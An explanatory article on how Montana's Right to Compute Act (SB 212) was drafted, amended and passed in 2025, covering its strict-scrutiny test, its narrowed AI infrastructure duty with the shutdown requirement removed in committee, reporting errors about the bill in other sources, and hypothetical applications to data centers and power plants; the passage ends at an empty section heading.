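# Montana's Right to Compute Act (SB 212): how it passed the 2025 legislature and became law

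## What is the Right to Compute Act, and where did it come from?

The Right to Compute Act is a Montana statute that limits how far state and local government may restrict the private ownership and use of computers, software and other means of processing information. State senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, sponsored it as Senate Bill 212 (SB 212) in the 2025 legislative session, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it that April. The final text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires restrictions on lawful computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act's one duty for private parties is that some operators who let an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a dam, must write a risk management policy. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee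 Computational Freedom* (2025), published a week after the signing, noted that no other US state had put such a right into law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to do so, but that claim is harder to check.

Lawyers call a test of this kind strict scrutiny. Ordinarily, a court upholds a law unless the challenger shows that it is not a reasonable means to a legitimate end. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its aim is of the highest importance and that the law restricts no more than that aim requires. Suppose a county banned servers in private homes because of the noise. The county would probably win under the ordinary test, but under strict scrutiny it would have to explain, among other things, why a noise limit would not be enough. The Montana act doesn't use the phrase "strict scrutiny",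 but its wording is the usual formula for it, and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, used the term for a parallel bill in New Hampshire.

### How a bill becomes law in Montana

Montana's legislature has 50 senators and 100 representatives. It meets only in odd-numbered years, for 90 days, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Legislature*. A bill that dies in one regular session usually has to wait two years for the next. Zolnikov told Murphy (2025), a reporter for the University of Montana's Legislative News Service, "You only have one shot to do it and do it right."

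*The Legislator's Handbook* (2024), the Montana Legislature's guide for members, describes how a committee considers a bill. After a formal first reading, the presiding officer sends the bill to a committee, which holds a public hearing. The sponsor opens, supporters and then opponents testify, and members ask questions. If someone outside the legislature brought the idea to the sponsor, the sponsor may introduce that person, who should then testify first. The committee usually votes on a later day, at a meeting called executive action, where members may also amend the bill. The public can watch this meeting but cannot testify.

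A bill that the committee recommends goes to the whole chamber for two votes. On second reading, members debate the bill and may amend it again, and a bill that loses this vote drops out, as the Montana Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* explains. On third reading, members vote yes or no without debate or amendment, and the journal records each member's vote. The bill then goes through the same steps in the other chamber, which "concurs" in the bill rather than "passing" it. The sponsor takes no part in the second chamber's floor debate, so a member there has to carry the bill. If the second chamber changes nothing, staff print the final text, known as the enrolled bill, and the presiding officers sign it and send it to the governor. The governor can sign it, veto it or send it back with proposed amendments. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law after 10 days.

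Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, by 32 to 18 in the Senate and 58 to 42 in the House, according to the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Lawmakers of Montana* (2025). They had held a supermajority in 2023 but lost it after redistricting, Montana Public Radio (2025) reported when the session opened on January 6. They could still have passed SB 212 without any Democratic votes, because an ordinary bill needs only simple majorities. With 90 seats in total, they were ten votes short of the two-thirds of all 150 legislators needed to send a constitutional amendment to voters.

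### The sponsor

Zolnikov served in the Montana House from 2013 to 2020 and entered the Senate in 2023. His wife, Representative Katie Zolnikov, was Speaker Pro Tempore of the House during the 2025 session. He became known for his work on privacy. Murphy recounts that Zolnikov, at 26, kept a "black helicopter award" on his desk, a joke about his worries over surveillance, which some people saw as conspiracy theory. A few months later, Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of the National Security Agency's spying, which made those worries harder to dismiss.

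In 2023 Zolnikov sponsored the state's consumer data privacy law (SB 384), which passed unanimously and was signed by Gianforte on May 19. In the same session he also sponsored a "right-to-mine" law (SB 178), which protects cryptocurrency mining, the computing work that keeps a currency like Bitcoin running. Montana and Arkansas were among the first states to pass one, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. In 2025, alongside SB 212, he sponsored a bill on neural data (SB 163), meaning recordings of brain activity made with an electronic device. The bill requires companies to get a consumer's express consent before they collect, use or disclose such data.

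The consumer privacy law and the neural data bill restrict what companies may do with people's information, while the right-to-mine law and SB 212 limit what government may do to people who run computers. It is therefore hard to describe Zolnikov as an opponent of technology regulation in general, and the same is true of his colleagues. MultiState counted 48 AI-related bills in Montana's 2025 session, and the legislature passed several that restrict AI, including bills on election deepfakes and on government use of AI to classify people. Zolnikov's own bills reflect a preference for acting early. He told Pluribus News that he looks at what is coming, works out how it could harm or help, and steers it toward the helpful side.

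### Where the idea came from

People were advocating for a right to compute before there was a bill. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, an early February 2025 article that quotes most of the people involved, traces the movement to older campaigns for access to cryptography and more recent ones for the cryptocurrency industry. By that account, SB 212 grew out of Zolnikov's own right-to-mine law and extends its protection from cryptocurrency mining to nearly all uses of computers.

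Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who lives in Germany and works for an AI startup based in Dubai, helped name the idea. He published an article called "The Right to Compute" in October 2023, launched a website called Right to Compute around the start of 2024, and developed a model policy. The site argues that a computer amplifies thought as a printing press amplifies speech, so a government that protects free speech but restricts presses, or protects free thought but restricts computers, protects very little.

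The site also cites thresholds in AI rules as a reason to worry about computing power in particular. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model, at 10²⁶ for models in general and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵. Officials could change these numbers without new legislation, and the site presents them as only the beginning.

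Cobb had moved to New Hampshire as part of the Free State Project, a campaign that encourages libertarians to settle there, and he came to know Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative. Ammon told Pluribus News that he got the idea for his own measure, a proposed amendment to the New Hampshire constitution called CACR 6, from Cobb. Its text, in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), declared that the right of individuals to use "computation resources" "shall not be infringed", and it barred discriminatory rates or restrictions that unreasonably burden the right. The amendment went much further than Montana's bill in one respect, because a constitutional right binds the legislature, while a later legislature can repeal or override a statute.

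CACR 6 also failed, with a House committee voting 17–0 against it in November 2025 and the House killing it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. Ammon then turned to an ordinary statute, HB 1124. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws, say the new bill's legal test is almost word for word the same as the one in Montana's act. So the borrowing visible in the texts went from Montana to New Hampshire.

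It is less clear whether there was any influence in the other direction. The two measures appeared within days of each other in January 2025 and share an idea, but little language. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), Zolnikov's bill, does not contain the phrase "shall not be infringed". It grounds the right in the property and free expression clauses of Montana's constitution and applies the strict scrutiny formula. Unlike CACR 6, it also requires that AI systems controlling infrastructure can be shut down. The *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures to Propose the Right to Compute Amendment*, from activists in Cobb's circle, repeats much of the website's text. It went up on January 22, two days before SB 212 was introduced, and urged other states to follow New Hampshire.

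### Who wrote the Montana bill

Pluribus News reports that the Montana bill "emerged from" the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Helena that advocates lighter regulation, cryptocurrency and abundant energy. The institute dates from 2020 (Charity Navigator, *Frontier Institute Inc*), and Kendall Cotton is its founder and chief executive (Frazier and Cotton, 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast). Tanner Avery, who ran its Center for New Frontiers, spoke for the institute on the bill.

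Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, sits on the institute's board, as Pluribus News reported in 2025, so the group did not have to find and persuade him. The tie may be several years old. InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute* lists him as a board member and calls him a former legislator, which was true only in 2021 and 2022, between his House and Senate service.

It is harder to establish how much of the wording the institute supplied, because later accounts give it more credit than earlier ones. In February 2025 the Right to Compute site described SB 212 as following the institute's recommendations. In August, Boeh (2025) wrote in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* that "our friends" at the institute "had a hand in the drafting of the bill". Barkley and Chinault credit the act to the work of Avery and his team. All of these writers are allies with a reason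 to be generous, and none identifies a sentence that the institute wrote. Boeh also lists human override mechanisms and annual reviews among the law's provisions, but these were in the introduced bill and not in the version that passed, so her account is not a very reliable guide to the text.

Legislative procedure allows outsiders to contribute heavily to a bill. Staff of the Legislative Services Division formally draft every bill, and the Montana Legislature's handbook describes the staff drafter as an "impartial technician" who puts the requester's policy into legal language and may not decide the policy. It also prompts legislators to hand over any draft that a citizen, lobbyist or other body has already prepared, and any model from another state. The institute could therefore have supplied anything from a policy memo to a nearly finished bill. A committee amendment requested by Zolnikov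 and published by the Montana Legislature (2025) lists Jason Mohr, a staff member, as drafter. This doesn't establish that Mohr drafted the original bill, since the analyst assigned to a committee usually writes its amendments.

Two other possible authors look unlikely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had argued for a "freedom to innovate" for decades and supported the bill, but he said in *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, an article reproduced on the institute's site, that he was not involved in writing it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies model bills to state legislators, has a right-to-compute model essentially identical to Montana's law. But the article calls Montana's bill the original, which suggests that ALEC copied it.

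### What its backers were reacting to

Avery told Pluribus News that the Montana legislation was partly a response to the more than 600 AI-related bills that appeared in the states in 2024. (Murphy cites a count of 450 from the National Conference of State Legislatures.) Avery worried that duties on AI developers and users could stifle startups and open-source models. Zolnikov spoke in similar terms, blaming "fear mongering" for the direction of most states and saying that he wanted Montana to stand out as friendly to technology.

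Cobb pointed to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety requirements on the most powerful AI models to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Ammon said he drafted the New Hampshire amendment largely because of Biden's executive order, which he considered an overreach that might favor the biggest companies over startups. SB 212 reflects a similar wariness of AI regulation, but neither measure should be taken as the reason for it.

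Both of those threats were gone by the time Zolnikov introduced his bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and President Trump had rescinded Biden's order in his first days in office. Montana's act could not have affected either one anyway, because it binds only Montana's state and local government and expressly leaves federal law alone. Avery's reason, the spread of state AI bills, is the one that fits what the act can do, which is hinder similar rules in Montana. The bill's preamble includes a complaint about far-reaching restrictions by "federal and state governments", but a preamble in Montana is a statement of reasons and has no legal force.

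### From draft request to introduction

LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a log of the bill's official actions, shows that the Legislative Services Division assigned a drafter to the bill, then known as request LC0292, on September 23, 2024. This was before any of these public statements and six weeks before the November election. Zolnikov could request a draft so early because he was not on the ballot. His Senate term runs from 2023 to 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Zolnikov*. Senators in mid-term may request drafts at any time, and drafting begins in earnest in the September before a session, according to the Montana Legislature's *Drafting Bills*.

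Ammon submitted his New Hampshire amendment, CACR 6, on December 19, 2024, nearly three months after Zolnikov's Montana request had a drafter in September. CACR 6 is therefore unlikely to have prompted Zolnikov's request, although the Montana bill's wording could have changed a good deal after drafting began.

The next step in the log came 16 weeks later, on January 13, 2025, a week into the session, when the draft entered legal review. A staff attorney checks the text at that stage, and from then on anyone who knew the draft's number could request a copy. Editing followed on January 16 and proofreading on January 20. On January 21 the draft reached final drafter review, the stage at which the legislature posts a draft's text on its website. Staff finished the bill on January 24 and delivered it to Zolnikov, who introduced it the same day.

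## What did the bill say, and how was it changed?

SB 212 has ten sections, three of which contain its main provisions. Section 2 gives the reason for protecting computing, section 3 sets the test that government restrictions must pass, and section 4 covers AI in critical infrastructure. Most of the hard questions, though, come from the definitions in section 7.

### The right and the test

Section 2 of the enacted text starts from two rights in the Montana constitution: the right to acquire, possess and protect property (Article II, section 3) and freedom of expression (Article II, section 7). The legislature found that these rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. It was therefore claiming to recognize an existing constitutional right. The bill did not amend the constitution, and the courts may disagree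 with the legislature's reading of it.

Section 3, now Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), applies the strict scrutiny test to government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes. The sentence contains an ambiguous clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". It could mean that every restriction on computing infringes these rights and so has to pass the test. It could also be a condition, requiring a challenger to show first that a particular restriction infringes property or expression rights. A city defending an ordinance would prefer the second reading. Section 2 gives some support to the first, because it applies the same test to "any restrictions" and leaves the clause out.

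The bill defines computational resources very broadly, as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps anyone compute or that stores, transmits or uses information. Phones, server farms and encryption software all qualify. Read literally, the definition also covers non-digital storage such as filing cabinets. "Government actions" include laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices at every level of state and local government, if they restrict the "common or intended use" of the resource by its owner or the owner's invitees.

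A compelling government interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and less restrictive means must be unable to achieve it. The act gives four examples:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content with actual knowledge of what it is;
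- preventing or abating common law nuisances from physical data centers, such as noise that unreasonably interferes with the neighbors' use of their land.

Zolnikov described these limits to a House committee as exceptions: "you have the right to do this thing, except for these things", as Desroches reported in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence*. In the bill's text, however, the list is open, so a government can argue for an interest that is not on it. Even a rule that serves a listed interest must be necessary and narrowly tailored. A city that banned all image-generating software to stop deepfakes would be pursuing a listed interest but would probably still lose.

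### The infrastructure duty

Section 4 requires the deployer to develop a risk management policy when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough on its own.

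The deployer writes this policy "after deploying the system", and the act sets no deadline. The act also doesn't require the deployer to file, test, update or follow the policy, and it names no regulator or penalty.

The list of facilities comes from a trespassing law. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) has 22 entries, including power plants, water treatment plants, dams, refineries, railroad tracks, prisons and military installations, but not data centers. Lawmakers changed this list in the same session through HB 257, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Critical Infrastructure Protection Laws* (2025). Previously, a listed site counted only if it had a fence or a no-entry sign. HB 257 dropped that condition for most sites and added broadband and other wired communications. These changes extended SB 212's AI duty to more facilities, although HB 257 is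 about trespass and vandalism and does not mention AI.

The definition of "critical" AI narrows the duty again. A system counts only if it was designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision", or if it is a substantial factor in making one. The definition excludes systems for performing narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a human has finished, preparing an assessment, or detecting patterns in decisions. It also excludes a long list of ordinary software, from spreadsheets to antivirus programs, and chatbots with a use policy that forbids unlawful content. MultiState called the result "a pretty narrow safety requirement".

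How narrow it is depends on what counts as a "consequential" decision, which neither the bill nor Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) defines. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions with a significant effect on a person's access to things like jobs, housing and loans. That meaning suits a law against discrimination, but it fits awkwardly with decisions about operating a dam.

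The bill also has smaller slips. Section 4 cites "the ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard", which appears to be a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The error remains in the state code, in Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). It probably does little harm, since a deployer may use any other recognized framework. The first of the four listed interests also refers to facilities controlled by any AI system, but the duty covers only critical systems.

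### What the committee changed

The introduced bill had a much stronger infrastructure duty than the act does. On February 25, 2025, the Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee adopted an amendment, requested by Zolnikov himself, that replaced that duty. The table compares the introduced text with the act.

| Part of the bill | As introduced | As enacted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
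| Test for restrictions | Compelling interest "in public health or safety" | Compelling interest in "protecting the public" | Looser for government |
| List of "government actions" | Includes "fee" | Omits "fee" | Looser for government |
| First listed interest | Ensuring that operators can shut down AI in critical infrastructure and return it to human control | Ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy | Tighter for government |
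| AI systems under the infrastructure duty | Any AI system that controls a facility | Only "critical" AI, with exceptions | Looser for deployers |
| Human control | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control within a reasonable time, and must consider disruptions from a full shutdown | No such duty | Looser for deployers |
| Content of the risk policy | Fallback mechanism, plus a redundancy and mitigation plan for running the facility without the AI | A "reasonable" policy that considers a recognized framework | Mostly looser for deployers |
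| Review and testing | Every year | None | Looser for deployers |
| Federal plans | Not mentioned | Count as compliance | Looser for deployers |
| Findings; computational resources; fraud, deepfake and nuisance interests; intellectual property; federal law | | Same as introduced | None |

The amendment eased the requirements on both groups that the bill binds, especially deployers. They no longer have to keep a way of running a facility without its AI, and many of them now have no duty under the bill. The only new requirement for deployers is to consider an outside framework when they write the policy, since the introduced bill didn't name one.

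The changes also helped state and local governments and weakened protection for the people whose computing the act covers. If a county wanted to restrict a data center because it would raise everyone's electricity bills, the introduced bill would have required the county to present higher bills as a matter of health or safety. Now the county can argue that it is protecting the public, although it must still show that the interest is "of the highest order". Removing the word "fee" makes it easier to charge data centers for the costs they impose. A company could still argue that a fee is a kind of "policy" or "condition", but a court would probably give weight to lawmakers' decision to remove the word.

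The change to the first listed interest has the opposite effect. Under the introduced bill, a state agency that wanted to require an off switch for AI at dams could have pointed to the list. Now it has to justify the requirement itself, and a deployer could reply that a written policy is the less restrictive means. The agency might well win anyway, because protecting people downstream from a dam failure is about as compelling as government interests get.

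### Reports that missed the change

Several accounts still described the shutdown duty after the committee removed it. On March 24, four weeks after the amendment, Desroches reported for Yellowstone Public Radio that the bill "sets up mechanisms to return a critical AI system to human control" in an emergency. The amendment that deleted those mechanisms also added the word "critical", so the report seems to mix the two versions.

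An April 21 press release from Haltia.AI, a Dubai startup that gives technical support to the Right to Compute website, got more wrong, even though it came out after the signing. The copy published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025) presents a shutdown mechanism, an annual risk review and a test limited to "public health or safety" as law. All three come from the introduced bill, which suggests that the writer never looked at the final one. The release's quoted wording for the shutdown mechanism matches neither version. Boeh's August article made much the same mistake.

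Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, last updated in January 2026, also still gives the bill a title that includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* lists the same provision and describes the bill as "under deliberation". The act does not require an off switch for AI in critical infrastructure, but a reader of any of these sources would conclude that it does.

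### Example: a town bans data centers

Missoula's new zoning code, for example, allows data centers only in heavy industrial areas, and the city has not designated any such areas, as Fairbanks reported in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. A developer would have to persuade the planning commission and the city council to rezone the land. Weiss (2026) reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* that the council also broadened its definition of a data center in October 2026 to close what city staff called a "loophole".

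CubCloud AI, a local company that wants to expand, sued the city on November 4. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports the company's argument that the city's rules serve no compelling interest and are not narrowly tailored. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group, represents the company through the Frontier Institute's Big Sky Legal Project. SB 212 emerged from the Frontier Institute, a think tank that is now helping to enforce it.

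The first steps look easy for a company in this position, because a city is a government entity, an ordinance is a government action, and a data center is infrastructure for processing and storing data. The city could reply that zoning regulates land and leaves people free to use their computers elsewhere. It could also argue from the ambiguous clause in section 3 that ordinary zoning doesn't infringe anyone's fundamental rights. Either reply might succeed, but the act expressly covers ordinances and treats data center nuisances as a reason to regulate, which would make little sense if it didn't apply to local land-use rules.

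The city would then need a compelling interest. The nuisance example helps the city, and the word "prevent" means that it doesn't have to wait until the noise starts. Water use and electricity demand are harder to justify regulating because they may not amount to a common law nuisance. The city would have to argue that they belong on the list of compelling interests, which is open.

Any outright ban is most vulnerable on narrow tailoring, because limits on noise and rules on cooling water or backup generators would be less restrictive. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute makes a related argument about CubCloud. He says the city's "blanket restrictions" can't be narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution because they apply to this company too. The city's best answer may be that a developer can still ask for rezoning, but much would depend on whether the developer had a real chance of getting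 it.

Missoula County, which has its own rules outside the city, was more cautious. In July 2026 its commissioners paused data center construction for up to a year while staff studied noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). In November they accepted an impact study and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). A temporary pause followed by rules based on a study should be easier to defend under this act than a ban, because the county would have evidence that each rule is "demonstrably necessary".

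Elsewhere the act has left officials unsure what they may do. Vanderby (2026) reported in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* that Yellowstone County faces a proposal for a data center on 5,000 acres near Broadview. "We don't know what we have the power to do", said county commission chair Mark Morse. Not every legal obstacle there comes from SB 212. Residents want an ordinance that would require two-thirds of voters to approve any data center. Drew reported that the deputy county attorney questioned the proposed ordinance in July, citing a Montana Supreme Court ruling against a citizens' initiative on wind farms because it exceeded the county's zoning powers.

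Some of this uncertainty arises because SB 212 uses a general test. Zolnikov's earlier right-to-mine law, in Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025), forbids cities and counties to exclude a cryptocurrency mining business from an industrial zone. An official can tell from that rule what to do, but under SB 212 has to guess how a judge will weigh the evidence.

### Example: a power plant partly run by AI

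The act would cover a power plant where a machine learning system sets the output of some turbines and staff control the rest, because power plants are on the facility list and control "in part" is enough. A conventional controller that follows fixed rules would not count, since the act defines an AI system as "machine learning-based".

The plant's owner would then ask whether the system makes consequential decisions. In ordinary English it does, because a bad decision could cut off power to thousands of homes. But the owner could argue that the term has the meaning it had in Colorado, and that adjusting a turbine has nothing to do with anyone's job or loan. If a court agreed, section 4 would rarely apply to the facilities it was written for. The owner could also call the adjustment a "narrow procedural task". If the system only forecast demand for a human who then chose the output, it might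 fall under the exception for preparatory work.

If the duty does apply, the owner must write a reasonable policy at some point after switching the system on. The introduced bill required a working return to human control and a tested plan for operating without the AI, so an owner whose staff had forgotten over the years how to run those turbines by hand would have been breaking the law. Under the act, that owner can comply with a document that discusses the risk.

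### Can the act bind the legislature?

The bill's definitions cover laws passed by the legislature itself. A government action can be "any law", and government entities include the state and "any branch" of it. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the Appleseed AI newsletter, reads these definitions literally and argues that Montana's legislature must now justify its restrictions on AI with evidence, whereas a judge would otherwise accept any conceivable reason, even one that lawmakers never considered.

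That is a fair account of what the act asks of lawmakers, but it probably overstates what a court could do if they ignored it. The reasoning here is an inference from general legal principles and not from a ruling on the act. SB 212 is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal or override it. Suppose the 2027 legislature required a license for large AI models and didn't mention SB 212 at all. A court would probably still treat the license law as an exception, because the later or more specific of two conflicting statutes usually prevails. Lawmakers could also simply prohibit a use of computers, and then it would no longer be one of the "lawful purposes" that the act protects. (A city could hardly use the same trick, because then the act would protect nothing.)

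The finding in section 2 offers one way around this. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed that Article II of the constitution includes a right to compute, a later legislature could not override that right by statute. But that limit would come from the constitution rather than from the finding. The finding would be an argument for the court to consider, and a challenger could make the same argument without it.

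Cities, counties and state agencies are in a weaker position because they cannot repeal a state law. Even against them, the act does not create its own right to sue. It sits in a chapter of the code on state agency actions that affect private property, and it adopts that chapter's other provisions. One of these, according to Counsel Stack's *Montana § 2-10-204*, is titled "Suit to Invalidate State Agency Action". That title mentions only state agencies, so a company challenging a city, as CubCloud is, presumably has to rely on the general rules for contesting an ordinance in court.

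## Who spoke for and against the bill, and what did they argue?

SB 212 had one public hearing in each chamber. The Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee scheduled its hearing for February 4, 2025, and the House Business and Labor Committee held one on March 19. Zolnikov is the only person news reports identify as speaking at either hearing. Most of the recorded arguments about the bill come from interviews, press statements and opinion articles rather than testimony.

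### Why the trackers show other dates

LegiScan and Montana Free Press date the hearings January 30 and March 13, but these appear to be the days staff entered the hearings in the legislature's system. FastDemocracy's *SB 212* (2025), a bill-tracking page that preserves more of the Senate entry, has a line dated January 30 for a hearing on February 4 at 3 p.m. in Room 405. FastDemocracy's page for another bill from the same session, *HB 513* (2025), likewise has an entry dated February 18 for a hearing on February 21.

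In a news report, Desroches wrote that Zolnikov spoke to the House committee on Wednesday, March 19, six days after the logged hearing date. No similar report confirms that the Senate hearing went ahead as scheduled, although it presumably took place before the committee voted on February 25. February 4 and March 19 are the best dates to start looking for a recording.

### Who testified

No written witness list for either hearing seems to be available online, but that doesn't mean nobody opposed the bill. A record of who testified on SB 212 probably exists, at least as audio, because Montana committees have normally kept such lists. Minutes of the House Business and Labor Committee from the Montana Legislature (2021) list each witness and organization under "proponents" or "opponents", with the word "None" where nobody spoke. Minutes of the Senate's energy committee from the Montana Legislature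 (2023) list the participants in outline and refer readers to an audio recording.

No source mentions Tanner Avery or any of his colleagues at the Frontier Institute appearing at a hearing, although the bill originated there.

Neither LegiPlex (2025) nor Barkley's *AI* (2025) is evidence of testimony on the bill, though both could be mistaken for it. LegiPlex, another bill tracker, has a paragraph headed "Contention" which says opponents "might contend" that the risk management policy is an undue burden. The paragraph names nobody and reads like machine-written speculation. The same page lists an earlier version of this Montana bill under a title that begins "Enacting the Kansas", apparently in error. Barkley's *AI*, held in the legislature's archive, is a set of slides by Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute for a committee of Montana lawmakers. The slides date from November 12, 2025,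 seven months after the signing, and list the right to compute as "DONE in MT!"

### Zolnikov's case: the right first, the limits later

Zolnikov told the House committee that people would have the right to compute and that limits would follow, "if we could get them into code correctly". He was thinking of limits on misuse of AI, such as defrauding the public or endangering minors. In a late February interview for the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, he had said, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way".

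Under Zolnikov's plan, a developer may go ahead unless someone justifies a restriction, whereas a state that starts with broad rules makes the developer ask for an exemption. He also presented the plan as help for small innovators, and said he wanted Montana to avoid "the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)", presumably because a large company can afford to comply with complicated rules and a volunteer project can't.

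He was less fair to other states, which he described as "basically trying to ban everything". Most AI bills did not try to do that. Murphy reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures sorted them into three main types: government use of AI, deepfakes and consumer protection. Montana's legislature was considering bills of all three types.

Zolnikov's analogies also don't all support his argument. He told Murphy that the right to compute is basically the right to use technology, and gave "tools, vehicles, printing press" as examples. The printing press helps his case because courts treat restrictions on publishing with great suspicion, but vehicles are heavily regulated. States license drivers, require insurance and set speed limits, and no legislature has to show a compelling interest before it changes a speed limit. If a computer is like a car, the ordinary legal test should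 be enough for laws that restrict its use.

Zolnikov blamed "fear of the unknown" in a committee appearance and recalled a time when Americans found innovation exciting. *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sagner, 2025) quotes his remarks but doesn't say which committee heard them. Such fear may well explain some of the support for regulation, but that doesn't show whether a particular fear is justified. The bill's preamble is more balanced, acknowledging that technology industry leaders worry that some applications of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

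### Cohenour's bills as the "narrow" restrictions

Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat from East Helena, had three AI bills in the same session, and Zolnikov co-sponsored all of them, according to the Daily Montanan. The article presents them as examples of the narrow restrictions that Zolnikov's framework allows. The right-hand columns of the table show how well each bill matches an interest listed in SB 212 and what happened to it.

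| Bill | What it does | Closest listed interest in SB 212 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 513 | Gives people a property right in their name, voice and visual likeness | Deepfakes; deception and fraud | Signed May 13, 2025 |
| HB 514 | Penalizes extortion and threats that use real or digitally fabricated sexual images | Deepfakes | Signed May 13, 2025 |
| HB 556 | Would have regulated health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care | None | Tabled in committee |

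The Daily Montanan swapped the numbers of the first two bills. In the enrolled texts, the Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025) covers likeness rights, and its *House Bill No. 514* (2025) covers fabricated media. The 97–1 House vote that the article reports for HB 514 therefore almost certainly belongs to HB 513, which passed the House that day, February 28, according to Montana Free Press. Plural's *HB 514* (2025) dates HB 514's passage to March 4.

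The House Business and Labor committee heard HB 556 on February 28, less than three weeks before it took up SB 212. Drew Cziok, who handles government relations for BlueCross BlueShield of Montana, objected that the bill was "vague", and the company said that it may use automation to approve requests for care but never to deny them. Cohenour wanted regulators to be able to inspect insurers' software for bias. Her bill died in committee. Sagner dates this to February, but that seems unlikely because the Daily Montanan reported that the committee took no vote on February 28, the last day of the month. Nothing indicates that BlueCross BlueShield took a position on SB 212.

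The "start restricting" half of Zolnikov's plan worked for bills aimed at people who misuse someone's image or voice, but failed for the bill aimed at how companies use AI to make decisions. SB 212 wasn't yet law, so it didn't cause that failure, but it could affect later attempts. A state agency writing a rule like HB 556 today couldn't cite a listed interest and would have to argue that protecting patients from a wrongful denial is an interest "of the highest order". The agency would have a decent argument, but SB 212 would also give the insurer a new argument against the rule.

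Zolnikov also told the House committee that SB 212 would work well alongside the session's other AI bills. He was clearly right about Representative Braxton Mitchell's HB 178, which limits government agencies' own use of AI, while SB 212 protects private use. The two bills define an AI system in nearly the same words.

### The supporters outside the legislature

Avery, whose institute had the most direct stake in the bill, told Pluribus News, "For us, the use of technology is an extension of fundamental rights." He added that the market should stay open so that ideas can compete. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute enthusiastically welcomed the bill's introduction on X. He told Pluribus News that a right to compute reverses the burden of proof, so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty".

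Thierer is right about the burden of proof, but the comparison with a criminal trial is weaker. A trial determines whether someone has already done wrong, while a safety rule such as a building code addresses what might go wrong, without implying that builders are criminals.

Barkley made the longest public case for the bill while it was pending, in a newspaper commentary dated March 18, the day before the House hearing. He argued that existing laws already deal with harmful conduct, that many AI bills duplicate them, and that government should limit freedom only where its exercise demonstrably harms others. He also called SB 212 balanced. Much of that balance came from a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard he described as a key feature, with a reliable way to return infrastructure to human control and annual testing.

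The Senate committee had removed that safeguard three weeks earlier. The outdated description was still circulating in October, when Barkley sent an Ohio House committee the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), a letter with the full commentary attached. A shorter version, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Protecting our right to compute*, omits the passage on human control but still says that the government's interest must be in "health or safety", a limit that the committee had also removed. These changes affect Barkley's claim that the bill was balanced, because the only remaining requirement for infrastructure was to write a policy, but they don't affect his argument about duplicate laws.

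Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Murphy that she likes laws built on principles because laws about specific technologies go out of date. Murphy's article places this remark beside Zolnikov's bills, which makes her sound like a supporter, but she was talking about a general style of lawmaking, not SB 212. Her view also conflicts with half of Zolnikov's plan, since the restrictions he wanted to add later were supposed to be "narrow" and "detailed".

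### Does the act leave room to regulate AI?

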